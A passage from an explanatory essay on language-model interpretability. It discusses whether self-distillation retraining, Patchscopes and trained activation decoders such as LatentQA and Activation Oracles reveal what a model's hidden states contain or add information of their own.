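In other cases, retraining creates the representation. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, gave models short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums and asked how many of each the picture would contain. The programs list the edges in random order, so the shapes are much harder to count from the code than from the picture. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, which can process images, did no better from the code than the text-only models they were built from.

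Singh and colleagues trained linear probes to count the shapes from the hidden states for the code, and a second kind of probe to match those states with an image model's representation of the picture. Both did better than the same probes on randomly initialised networks, so some of the visual structure was readable. But the vision models had no more of it than their text-only counterparts, so the probes don't support the idea that the vision models represented the shapes internally and failed to use that information.

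The researchers then retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL by self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. The frozen copy received the picture, while the model being trained received only the code. That model learned to reproduce the copy's hidden states at every layer, at the token where the reply would begin. The training included no counts or instructions to count, and no picture had more than four shapes.

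After training, the student usually counted better from code than either original model, including on pictures with up to eight shapes. The gains were modest when the prompt contained worked examples. The improvement is evidence that the model can learn a visual representation of code, but not that it already had one, because the training target came from a run that was given the picture. The result comes from one artificial task, and Singh and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

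A retrained model is a different model, so its success shows only what training from the original weights can achieve. How much that success suggests about the original model depends on what the training supplied. A model retrained on thousands of stories like Lena's, each labelled with the right box, might learn to track tickets from scratch. Success is stronger evidence that the original model already had the information if the training supplied neither the answers nor a better representation.

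For factual questions, testing on facts outside the training set removes part of the problem, since training a model on one fact rarely teaches it another. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to better recall facts stored in their weights. The paper also found that such models recall less by default than they can, because telling them to think step by step improved their recall. They don't need this instruction for mathematics.

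### Translating hidden states into text

A probe can output only the answers its designer has listed. Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to describe a hidden state in free text. Biran and colleagues applied it to their two-step questions. They gave the model a prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by "x". They replaced the hidden state of "x" with the one they wanted to read, and the model continued the pattern by naming and describing what that state represented.

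When the model had answered a two-step question wrongly, this method still produced the right answer from the prompt's last token in 33% to 65% of cases, compared with 71% to 86% when the model had answered correctly. These results have the same weakness as the back-patching results. The researchers sampled three descriptions for every combination of source and target layer, or about 3,000 per question in a 32-layer model, and counted a success if any of them named the answer.

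Patchscopes may also produce an answer that the original state did not contain. If a state from layer 20 enters the second prompt at layer 5, it passes through layers 6 to 20 again, and the model may identify Yoko Ono only during this second pass. In that case, Patchscopes is a form of back-patching.

Later methods train the decoder. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt fine-tuned a language model to answer questions about another model's hidden states, using states paired with questions and answers. One could give such a decoder the states from Lena's story and ask where the ticket is. One can also write with the decoder, by using its gradient to change a hidden state so that the decoder would give a different answer. This resembles the edits to Othello-GPT that used a nonlinear probe, and it needs the same check on the original model's output.

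A decoder of this kind is far more powerful than a linear probe, so there is more reason to worry that it supplies the answer itself. The hidden states for Lena's story contain much of the text, so the decoder could use them to track the ticket from the red box to the blue one and answer "blue" even if the original model failed to track it. For a factual question, the decoder needs even less from the hidden states. If they reveal only that the question concerns the Volvo B58, it may still name the manufacturer from what it learned in its own training.

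*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a method without access to the hidden states could also succeed on the datasets that earlier papers had used to evaluate decoders. In controlled experiments, the decoders' descriptions often reflected information from the decoder rather than from the model under study.

The objection applies less when the decoder could not have obtained the information elsewhere. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained decoders on a wider range of tasks and tested them on models that had learned new information through fine-tuning. The decoders had never trained on hidden states from a fine-tuned model, but they still recovered information that was in neither the prompt nor their own training data, so it must have come from the hidden states.

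Some descriptions from such a decoder may still be unreliable, since it can fill gaps with plausible guesses. For Lena's ticket, the decoder should be compared with a second one that reads the story instead of the hidden states. If both output "blue" equally often when the model answers "red", the hidden states have added no information beyond the text. A stricter test would apply the decoder to two runs with the same story, one in which the model answers correctly and one in which it doesn't, and check whether the descriptions differ.
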